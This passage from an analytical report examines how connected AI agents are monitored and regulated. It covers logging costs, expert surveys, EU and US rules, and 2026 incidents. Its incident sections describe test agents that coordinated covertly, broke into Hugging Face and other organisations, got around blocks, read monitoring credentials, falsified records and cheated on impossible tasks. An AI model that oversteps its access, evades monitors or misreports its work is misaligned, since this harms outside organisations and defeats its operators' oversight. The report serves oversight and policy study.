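Some connections arise without anyone planning them. Two colleagues' agents may edit the same document or calendar, and coding agents already start helper agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Suppliers are adding agents to office software, so an update can give a firm new connections. Consumers' agents have started to use companies' customer services. A firm that lists only the connections it designed would miss all of these.

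Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice, but did not choose them as a representative sample, and they call their account a snapshot of a fast-moving market. But their findings are compatible with the Index, in which far more products supported a protocol for tools than one for agents. There is fairly good evidence that agents are gaining stronger links to tools, while large networks of cooperating agents were still mostly a prospect in mid-2026.

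### What practitioners report about monitoring

Rao and colleagues asked whether organisations could monitor the AI systems they had, in three workshops in April and May 2025. The surveys above did not cover this question. The first two workshops included 33 people from federal agencies and 26 outside experts. Of the 157 participants in the third, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as people who deploy or distribute AI, though participants could choose several roles. The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme.

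The team's review of published research began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as they followed references and added participants' suggestions. They stopped collecting papers in June 2025, about nine months before the report was published in March 2026, so the evidence predates much of the recent growth in tools that let agents act.

Workshop participants talked more about how people use and understand AI systems, while the papers focused more on attacks and misuse. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the human side of monitoring. The difference could also reflect who attended, since having more security staff at the workshop might have changed the balance.

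The report describes a problem with fragmented logs that better storage alone would not solve. Messages take time to travel, so nobody can record the state of every agent at the same instant. If a purchasing agent's clock is two seconds ahead of a warehouse's, and the warehouse receives an order one second after the agent sends it, the combined log will show the order arriving a second before it was sent. An investigator who trusted the timestamps could conclude that something else had triggered the delivery. A person can work out the true sequence of a few events, but a monitor that follows thousands needs a shared identifier for each task.

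Suppliers and customers had poor visibility into each other's use of data and models. Participants said they could not see what outside applications would do with their data. Developers often do not know how customers use their models unless the customers monitor that use and report back. Even a willing customer may be unable to share its logs, because they contain personal data or because it has promised its own clients confidentiality. Participants also struggled to check new features as suppliers added them. Some did not know which AI services their staff used, because staff could use personal accounts and devices.

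Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams of investigators tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. The exercise gives some idea of how much access matters, and it is one of the few direct comparisons of investigators with different levels of visibility. However, only one team lacked the data, and the teams were examining a model before release rather than monitoring a connected system.

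Scaling human review was another common concern. When a firm extends a system to new users or sites, the number of outputs grows at once, but hiring and training reviewers takes time. Participants asked how human reviewers should work alongside AI models that grade other models' outputs. The report doesn't answer this, or say who should fix a problem once someone finds it. For example, if a bank's reviewer notices that a supplier's model has started to misread documents, the bank may be able to stop using the model but not fix it.

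Weak incentives and slow approval can keep firms from collecting information that would be useful to them, even when the monitoring technology exists. Participants said that customers may not pay for monitoring as an extra feature and that firms have little reason to report incidents. One participant said that an organisation could take months to approve a study of how people used a system, by which time the system might have changed.

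The report covers an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, so it mostly leaves out problems several steps further along a supply chain. For example, a lender would find plenty about monitoring its credit model, but little about a fault in the data that a supplier's supplier used to train the model.

### The cost of keeping and checking logs

In the opinion article *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, obtain their credit histories and flag legal risks. They argue that recording every model call, reasoning step, tool use and message would cost too much to store and process. Even if the bank could pay for this, it would still lack a complete record, because several companies hold parts of it and do not share them.

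They recommend more detailed monitoring where the stakes are higher. An agent that summarises meeting notes does not need the same records as one that runs checks on a loan application. This is sensible for separate systems, but if the loan agent reads the meeting summaries, an error in a low-stakes system can affect a high-stakes decision. A firm would therefore need to classify an agent by the decisions its output can affect as well as by its own task.

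Srikumar and Nguyen also point to cybersecurity, where firms reduced costs by recording a sample of network traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. A sample can reveal that traffic has doubled, but it usually misses the one message that caused a particular failure. The choice of what to sample matters even when a firm keeps most of its records. If it records each step with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it has a complete record of only 35% of ten-step tasks (0.9^10). If it instead records every step of a random 90% of tasks, it has a complete record of 90% of them at the same cost.

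The second method is harder when a task involves more than one company. If two companies each independently choose a random half of all tasks to record completely, both will have complete records for only about a quarter of the tasks. A shared rule for choosing would give them the same half. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a standard format for listing the models, tools and data an agent used. Such a format would be much more useful for tracing failures if companies also used a common task number and a common sampling rule.

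Automated checks also require computing, though developers can reduce the amount. Anthropic uses programs called constitutional classifiers to look for violations of its policies in a model's output. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, these once added 23% to the computing needed to run the model, and Anthropic brought this down to about 1%. It now screens all output with a check that uses little computing and sends only suspicious cases to one that uses more. For instance, if the first check adds 0.5% and flags 2% of the output for a second check that would add 23% if applied to everything, the total is 0.5% + (0.02 × 23%), or about 1%.

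Savings this large weaken the argument that monitoring every action must be unaffordable. But the expensive check only examines what the cheap check flags, so the quality of the monitoring depends heavily on the cheap check. The classifiers also look for known kinds of forbidden content, whereas recognising that an agent has paid the right amount to the wrong supplier requires knowledge of the business and may be harder to do cheaply.

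Staff to handle the alerts are a separate expense. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres, where analysts can face thousands of alerts a day. A bank's reviewer would also need to understand lending well enough to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one, and that kind of judgement may not get cheaper even if computing does.

The article also answers the objection that firms should restrict what agents can do instead of watching them. It supports restrictions but argues that they protect only against failures someone has foreseen. The two methods also complement each other. An agent that can contact only three approved services has fewer possible paths to record than one that can contact any website, so restricting its links makes its logs cheaper to keep and easier to interpret.

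### Expert opinion on multi-agent risks

Surveys of expert opinion can show how seriously specialists take the possibility that connected agents are failing, but not whether they are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

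One of the 24 categories, "multi-agent risks", includes cascading failures and a lack of shared information, but also conflict and collusion between agents and new security weaknesses. Of the 272 experts, 109 said they had expertise in this category. Each expert rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years.

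The top level, catastrophic harm, meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The North American blackout of 2003 would fall one level lower, judging by its estimated cost to the United States. Even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the experts on average gave every risk at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Five risks remained above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Multi-agent risks were not among the five, so their average was between about 5% and 10%.

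These percentages warrant caution. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Experts who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part, and each judged only the risks in their own field. The researchers describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

The category is also too broad to show whether respondents thought poor monitoring was the reason multi-agent systems are dangerous. An expert who feared that trading agents would collude and one who feared an undetected cascade would both have given it a high rating. The survey had no questions about how the risk would change if operators could see more of what agents do, or if firms connected fewer of them.

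The survey asked experts who should deal with each risk. For most risks, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They disagreed more about which actors were only moderately responsible. Saeri and colleagues give the example of multi-agent risks and say better data would not settle whether providers of computing power and data should be responsible for them. A complete log might show which company's component started a failure, but people would still have to decide how much responsibility belongs to the companies that made its spread possible.

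## Incident reports from AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Incident reports can show how well monitoring works when an AI agent leaves its owner's systems and enters someone else's. The experiments with connected agents could not test this.

Two well-known cases from 2025 were fairly simple. In July, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted his live database after he told it to change nothing. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state used its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations. In 2026, AI developers began reporting a different problem: agents in their own tests and training runs had entered other organisations' systems, although nobody had asked them to.

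### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant each agent to work alone, but the agents shared an internal repository of software packages, and about 1,200 of them used it as a message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained passwords and private code.

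OpenAI published a technical report in August with a dated account of what its staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | They leave one another messages, and some reach the internet. | An internal team observes both. |
| 26 and 27 June | They gain administrator access to the repository and probe the research network. | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders find the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
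| 4 to 6 July | Their heavy use makes the repository unavailable. | After a second alert, responders find the administrator access and rebuild the repository. |
| 7 to 9 July | Tests restart. Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. | The published timeline lists no alert. |
| 11 to 13 July | They attack Hugging Face. | The published timeline lists no alert. |
| 19 July | They take control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. | A third alert comes at 12:03 UTC, and staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
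| 20 July | | Staff connect their agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. |

The detection delay depends on which failure is being measured. Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, eight days before the third alert and nine days before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. But OpenAI staff had noticed the agents' messages in May, about two weeks after the first one, and responders saw them again in June. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. FirstEnergy had a similar problem in 2003, when automatic pages reached its computer support staff but its grid operators remained unaware.

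Within three hours of the third alert, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the tests almost three hours later.

### Two companies with half the record each

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its software uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to analyse the logs because they contained attack code, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the attacker as an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model the attacker used.

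The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its records included the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

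Hugging Face had a record of the attack but did not know whose agents had carried it out, while OpenAI had the agents' full reasoning but had not yet found out what they had attacked. The two companies could attribute the attack once they compared a few details, which did not require either to hand over its complete logs.

### Connections, alerts and misconduct

There is evidence for each of three possible explanations for the intrusion: OpenAI did not see the connections between its agents, it had alerts but did not act on them, or the agents misbehaved in a way that would have mattered even without connections.

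Connections made the attack much larger. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. After it also found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time. On the message board, 53 agents had posted after three hours and 76 after six, so the number was not constantly doubling. Many more joined later, as OpenAI launched further agents.

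The alerts gave OpenAI at least two chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That is fair for June, when staff let the test continue. But in July they took the repository offline and repaired the weaknesses they had found, and agents were still exchanging messages again within about a day of the restart. Stopping the test in June might have had the same result if staff had made the same diagnosis.

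Some of the misconduct did not depend on the message board. On 8 May, before the first message, a single agent tried to break into the repository because its task required files it could not reach. On 13 May, another used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised during the attack that their actions were unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat.

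The intrusion is therefore good evidence that hidden connections can enlarge a failure, but it cannot show how much they weakened monitoring. The agents also broke the rule that each should work alone, so the intrusion is not an example of monitoring failing while every component stayed within its limits.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the comparison after it knew what to look for. A page also might not have been enough, since the June responders investigated their alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

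An incident on 20 September suggests that this remained difficult. According to a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had left its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The run did not stop automatically and continued for two hours until people intervened. No court has tested the allegation. If it is accurate, an automatic stop could have ended the run about two hours earlier, while faster detection could have saved only a few minutes.

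### Six days of outside investigation

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. A person reading one message or file a minute would have needed about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read those alone.

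The investigators reconstructed events by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To find out how much activity the transcripts were missing, they chose 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had produced each. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

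Their account changed when they got better data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The word "PHASEONE" appeared in many messages, and they thought it meant a stage of a project. On their third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a much broader set of transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

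Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. Their investigation is a real example of the problem of shared errors between monitors. It was made harder by deliberate falsification, since about 7% of the transcripts contained a record that an agent had falsified, though the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot.

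Access to the agents' reasoning also affected what investigators thought the agents wanted. Hugging Face's investigators could see the attacker's actions, and according to IBTimes UK they believed the agents were after test materials and reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. An agent could download the same dataset for either purpose, so investigators might not be able to tell which it was from a log of actions alone.

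OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, and could remove confidential information before publication. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident, so OpenAI is the only source for which alerts it received and what its staff did about them.

### How long other incidents went unnoticed

Other incidents in 2026 were smaller. In the table, the operator is whoever ran the agent.

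| Incident | Began | When the operator knew | Who noticed first | Signal | Organisations involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | April | By July | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic and three companies |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By September | Apparently OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI and the Australian government |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | Combined security signals | OpenAI, Hugging Face and others |
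| OpenAI training run (alleged) | 20 September | Within minutes | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI and a chatbot provider |
| Indian organisations | Unclear | By 15 October | The AI developers | Internal reviews | At least two developers and several Indian organisations |
| WorkOS | 25 October | By 5 November | A WorkOS employee, on 30 October | Unusually heavy database use | A researcher and WorkOS |
| Perplexity | Late October | The attacker intended it | Perplexity | Probing in application logs | Perplexity and two other companies |

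Hensley (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*, summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI's agents looked for other ways in after websites blocked them during ordinary research. At Australia's Medicare statistics portal, an agent that was collecting data rather than taking a hacking test reached non-public files and health spending totals. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found. OpenAI took about three months to notify the Australian government.

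India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced on 15 October that several AI developers had told it about similar incidents. None of the Indian organisations involved had noticed them. *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, published in The Indian Express, reports that an official named OpenAI and Anthropic as the developers. In one case, agents working with data from an American company reached the systems of an Indian firm that had done work for that company. The Indian firm could have kept excellent records of its own AI use without knowing that these agents existed.

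iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* compares these cases with Anthropic's disclosure in July that Claude had broken into three companies during tests, using basic techniques such as weak passwords. Those companies had not noticed either. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April.

At WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, the delay was five days. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reports that an agent run by a security researcher had left its test environment and entered an internal sales tool. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected customer database, but only after the agent had finished copying records in bulk. The tool's connections to other systems gave the agent access to more data, but one of them also gave WorkOS its first warning. WorkOS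 learned whose agent it was when the researcher came forward after the company's public announcement.

Some attacks take much less than five days. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that criminals and state-backed groups have also adopted the software the WorkOS researcher used. In one case Microsoft investigated, an agent went from searching for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes.

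Monitoring worked much better at Perplexity, an AI search company. An attacker's agent probed its systems for about two weeks, at one point sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity's monitoring flagged the probing and its security controls blocked every attempt. Perplexity's staff also found files on the attacker's server showing successful break-ins at two other companies, and notified both. But the monitor was Perplexity's own commercial agent product, so the company had a reason to publicise its success.

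The organisations that noticed an intrusion themselves had all seen conspicuous activity, such as thousands of requests or bulk copying. In India, the agents mostly used credentials that someone had left exposed, which is probably harder to tell from an ordinary login. Even the organisations that noticed an intrusion could not identify the operator from their own records. This fits the Agent Index's finding that few agents give websites an identity the sites can check.

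### What explains the other incidents

The same three explanations apply unevenly to these incidents.

| Incident | Unseen connections | Alerts without action | Misconduct or attack on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Tests could reach real companies | None reported | Claude used weak passwords to break in |
| Medicare portal | None reported | None reported | The agent got around a block |
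| OpenAI training run (alleged) | The agent reached an outside chatbot | The run continued for two hours | The agent left its test environment |
| Indian organisations | In one case, a link through a business customer | None reported | Agents went beyond their tasks |
| WorkOS | An internal tool was open to the internet | None, because monitoring raised no timely alert | The agent guessed a weak credential |
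| Perplexity | None reported | Staff acted on the alert | A person directed the attack |

Every row describes misconduct or a deliberate attack, and most of these needed only one agent and one weakly protected system. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that CERT-In called the weaknesses conventional. A human intruder could have used the same exposed passwords, though the agency said AI found them faster and more thoroughly. Better passwords would have prevented several of these incidents without anyone having to understand a complex system.

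CERT-In also observed agents in separate operations finding and reusing the same exposed credential. Agents can do this without exchanging messages, as in a common-cause failure, so a monitor that looked only for communication between agents would miss it.

The lack of reported alerts in some incidents may be due to missing information rather than good monitoring. OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of the Hugging Face incident but much less about the Medicare portal, so outsiders cannot tell whether an alert in June went unread.

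### Which incidents become public

Most of these cases came from testing or training, where developers may remove safeguards that their products have. OpenAI found in early experiments that agents were far less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the software and instructions from its Codex coding product. The rate of incidents in tests is therefore a poor guide to the rate among customers. Customers may also connect agents to more systems than testers do, and have fewer specialists watching them.

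Companies also have considerable control over what the public learns. According to IBTimes UK, California alleged in a lawsuit of 16 November that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. If both numbers are right and refer to the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported at most a third of them. Not all of the more than 80 incidents were successful attacks. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations by early October. That figure doesn't show how many incidents there were, because one incident can affect many organisations and an organisation can be affected more than once.

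Reports surged after July partly because OpenAI began a large review of its agents' past internet use, which uncovered older cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The number of reports each month therefore partly reflects when companies looked for incidents, and the surge does not show that incidents became more common.

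Official investigations may provide more independent accounts. Spain's data protection agency is examining a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and obtained personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). Australia has opened a forensic investigation of the Medicare case.

As with outages, successful monitoring leaves few public reports. The Perplexity case became public partly because the attacker had left evidence about other companies. A company's complete record of alerts would also show false alarms and incidents that staff contained. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to let METR assess the monitoring of its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says outside assessors can get access to its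 monitoring systems, so METR may be able to examine alerts that never led to a public incident.

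## What laws and supervisory rules require to be monitored

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half the record of the July 2026 intrusion, and they established whose agents were responsible only after comparing details. A law could require companies to keep records that others can match against their own. But most laws on AI and finance regulate one unit at a time, such as an AI system, a bank or a developer, which may leave no one responsible for finding faults in the links between units.

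### What the EU AI Act counts as a system

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its main operating duties to high-risk AI systems, such as those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*). The definition does not specify where one system ends and another begins, so five connected models could count as five systems or as one.

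Most of the duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work, as a bank does with a credit model it has bought.

*Article 12* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. It does not require different suppliers' logs to share a task number, so an investigator might be unable to match two suppliers' logs even if both comply.

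Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, although neither training nor instructions prevented this bias in the experiments on it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

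*Article 72* comes closest to addressing connected systems. The provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, this must include an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems, and *Recital 155*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds other devices and software. The article gives no test for when an interaction is relevant. The provider also needs data from deployers and other sources, since it does not own the connected systems.

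Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines don't limit how long it may take to detect an incident. A provider that took nine days to learn of one, as OpenAI did in July, would still have 15 days from then to report it.

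To preserve evidence, the article also bars the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause before telling the authorities. This restriction applies only to the provider, so the supplier of a connected component could update that component in the meantime and change how the whole assembly behaves.

### What suppliers must tell each other

*Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and other components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish tools or components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

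The Omnibus, the July 2026 law that amended the Act, added detail for cases where a firm turns someone else's system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider. The original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But it can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

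These rules address supplier secrecy better than they address unrecorded interactions. The written agreement covers what the provider of a high-risk system needs from each supplier, but it does not expressly require suppliers to share information with each other. Such agreements would probably not reveal a problem like the overlap between a specialist dataset and a base model's training data.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The integrator, which assembles the parts into a product, is probably best placed to notice such problems, but it can do so only if it knows what its suppliers bought from others.

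### Postponed duties and new powers

Most of the duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, including those for credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The postponement covers Articles 12, 14, 25 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

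Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. They also dropped a planned binding template for the monitoring that Article 72 requires. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could matter a great deal for connected systems, because new connections could change a system's results without changing its design. For example, a lender might connect an old credit model to a new customer agent and data source. The Omnibus recital on this grace period does not mention new connections.

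The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models were not postponed, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties of companies that provide the most advanced models, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. It can evaluate these models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Latham & Watkins note that providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, separately from the reports on high-risk systems.

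The AI Office could therefore notice a common-cause failure that starts in a widely used model, but it has less control over what other companies build with the model. Under the Omnibus, it supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group developed both, with some exceptions. If another company built the system, a national authority generally supervises the system and the AI Office supervises the model, so both authorities are needed to investigate the link between them.

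### The loan chain under the Act

The Act lists AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. It also makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk. If each part of the five-component loan chain counts as a separate system, the Act would probably apply as follows.

| Component | Likely status as a separate system |
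|---|---|
| Document reader | Not high-risk if it only extracts text and figures |
| Fraud score | Not high-risk, because of the exception for fraud detection |
| Credit model | High-risk |
| Pricing model | High-risk if it evaluates creditworthiness |
| Customer agent | Not high-risk if it only guides applicants, but it must disclose that it is AI |

If the credit model is the only high-risk part, its supplier must build in logging, monitor its performance and report serious incidents. The supplier could correctly find a bias of 5% in the credit model, but these duties would not cover the other four components, which together would multiply the gap between the groups by about 1.22 (1.05 to the fourth power). The supplier might also have to analyse how the credit model interacts with the document reader, if that interaction counts as relevant, but it would need the document reader's records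 to do so.

If the whole chain instead counts as one system that the lender has assembled and put into service under its own name, the lender would be the provider of a high-risk system with a final ratio of about 1.28. It would then have to log, monitor and report on the combined result. The lender's legal duties can therefore be very different depending on whether the same five components count as one system or five, so a lender that wants fewer duties has a reason to describe them as five products.

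The lender is the only party likely to see the whole chain, because it receives the applications and signs the loans. As a deployer, it must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, but this duty covers only logs under its control. If a supplier runs the fraud score on its own servers, the lender may have only the score. A borrower may also take years to repay or default, so logs kept for just six months could be gone before anyone knows which applicants were creditworthy.

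The Omnibus makes an end-to-end check easier in one respect. Testing for bias between ethnic groups can require data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, and the Omnibus extends the permission to deployers. A lender can therefore collect ethnicity data for the test if this is strictly necessary. However, the permission does not oblige it to test, and a lender that fears the result might choose not to.

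All five suppliers could comply with the AI Act while nobody noticed the combined drift. A court could still hold the lender responsible for the final gap, because EU equality law forbids practices that put people of one ethnic origin or sex at an unjustified disadvantage in access to services, even without intent. A breach of fundamental-rights law also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act. But someone has to discover the gap before anyone can report it or take it to court.

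### What financial supervisors look at

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a bank is treated as meeting its duty to monitor a high-risk system if it follows the financial rules on internal governance. Whether anyone checks the whole loan chain may therefore depend on those rules.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its IT contracts, including the subcontractors behind important services. Before signing a contract for an important function, it must consider whether it would depend too heavily on one supplier or on several connected ones. It must also notify its supervisor of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

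Supervisors can combine these registers to find dependencies that no single firm can see. If 100 banks each report a contract with a different software company, and all 100 companies rent the same AI model, supervisors could find the shared model in the subcontractor entries. European supervisors can also designate suppliers as critical and inspect them directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In the UK, the Treasury designates critical suppliers to the financial sector under a similar regime.

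DORA is mainly about keeping services secure and available. It would cover an outage at the credit model's supplier, but probably not a loan chain that runs without interruption and rejects too many applicants from group B.

Guidance on banks' models comes closer to addressing that problem. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to consider the risk from their models in aggregate as well as one by one. They named interactions between models and reliance on the same data, assumptions or methods as sources of aggregate risk, and their guidance also covered models bought from outside suppliers. Under principles that took effect in May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority similarly expects banks to keep an inventory of their models that helps them identify how the models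 depend on one another.

A bank that followed this guidance closely would probably test the loan chain from end to end if it treated all five components as models. But it might classify the document reader or the customer agent as ordinary software and leave it out of the test. The UK principles also apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, so a small online lender could run the same chain without having to follow them.

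### US state laws on frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027.

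Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody as far as is known, so whether such an event must be reported could depend on how a developer interprets its agents' deception.

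The Californian law requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement does suit the incidents of 2026, most of which began inside developers' own tests. The law doesn't cover the loan chain. The lender and suppliers in that chain are probably too small to count as frontier developers, and a 28% gap in lending is not a catastrophe as the law defines it.

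### Three tiers of governance

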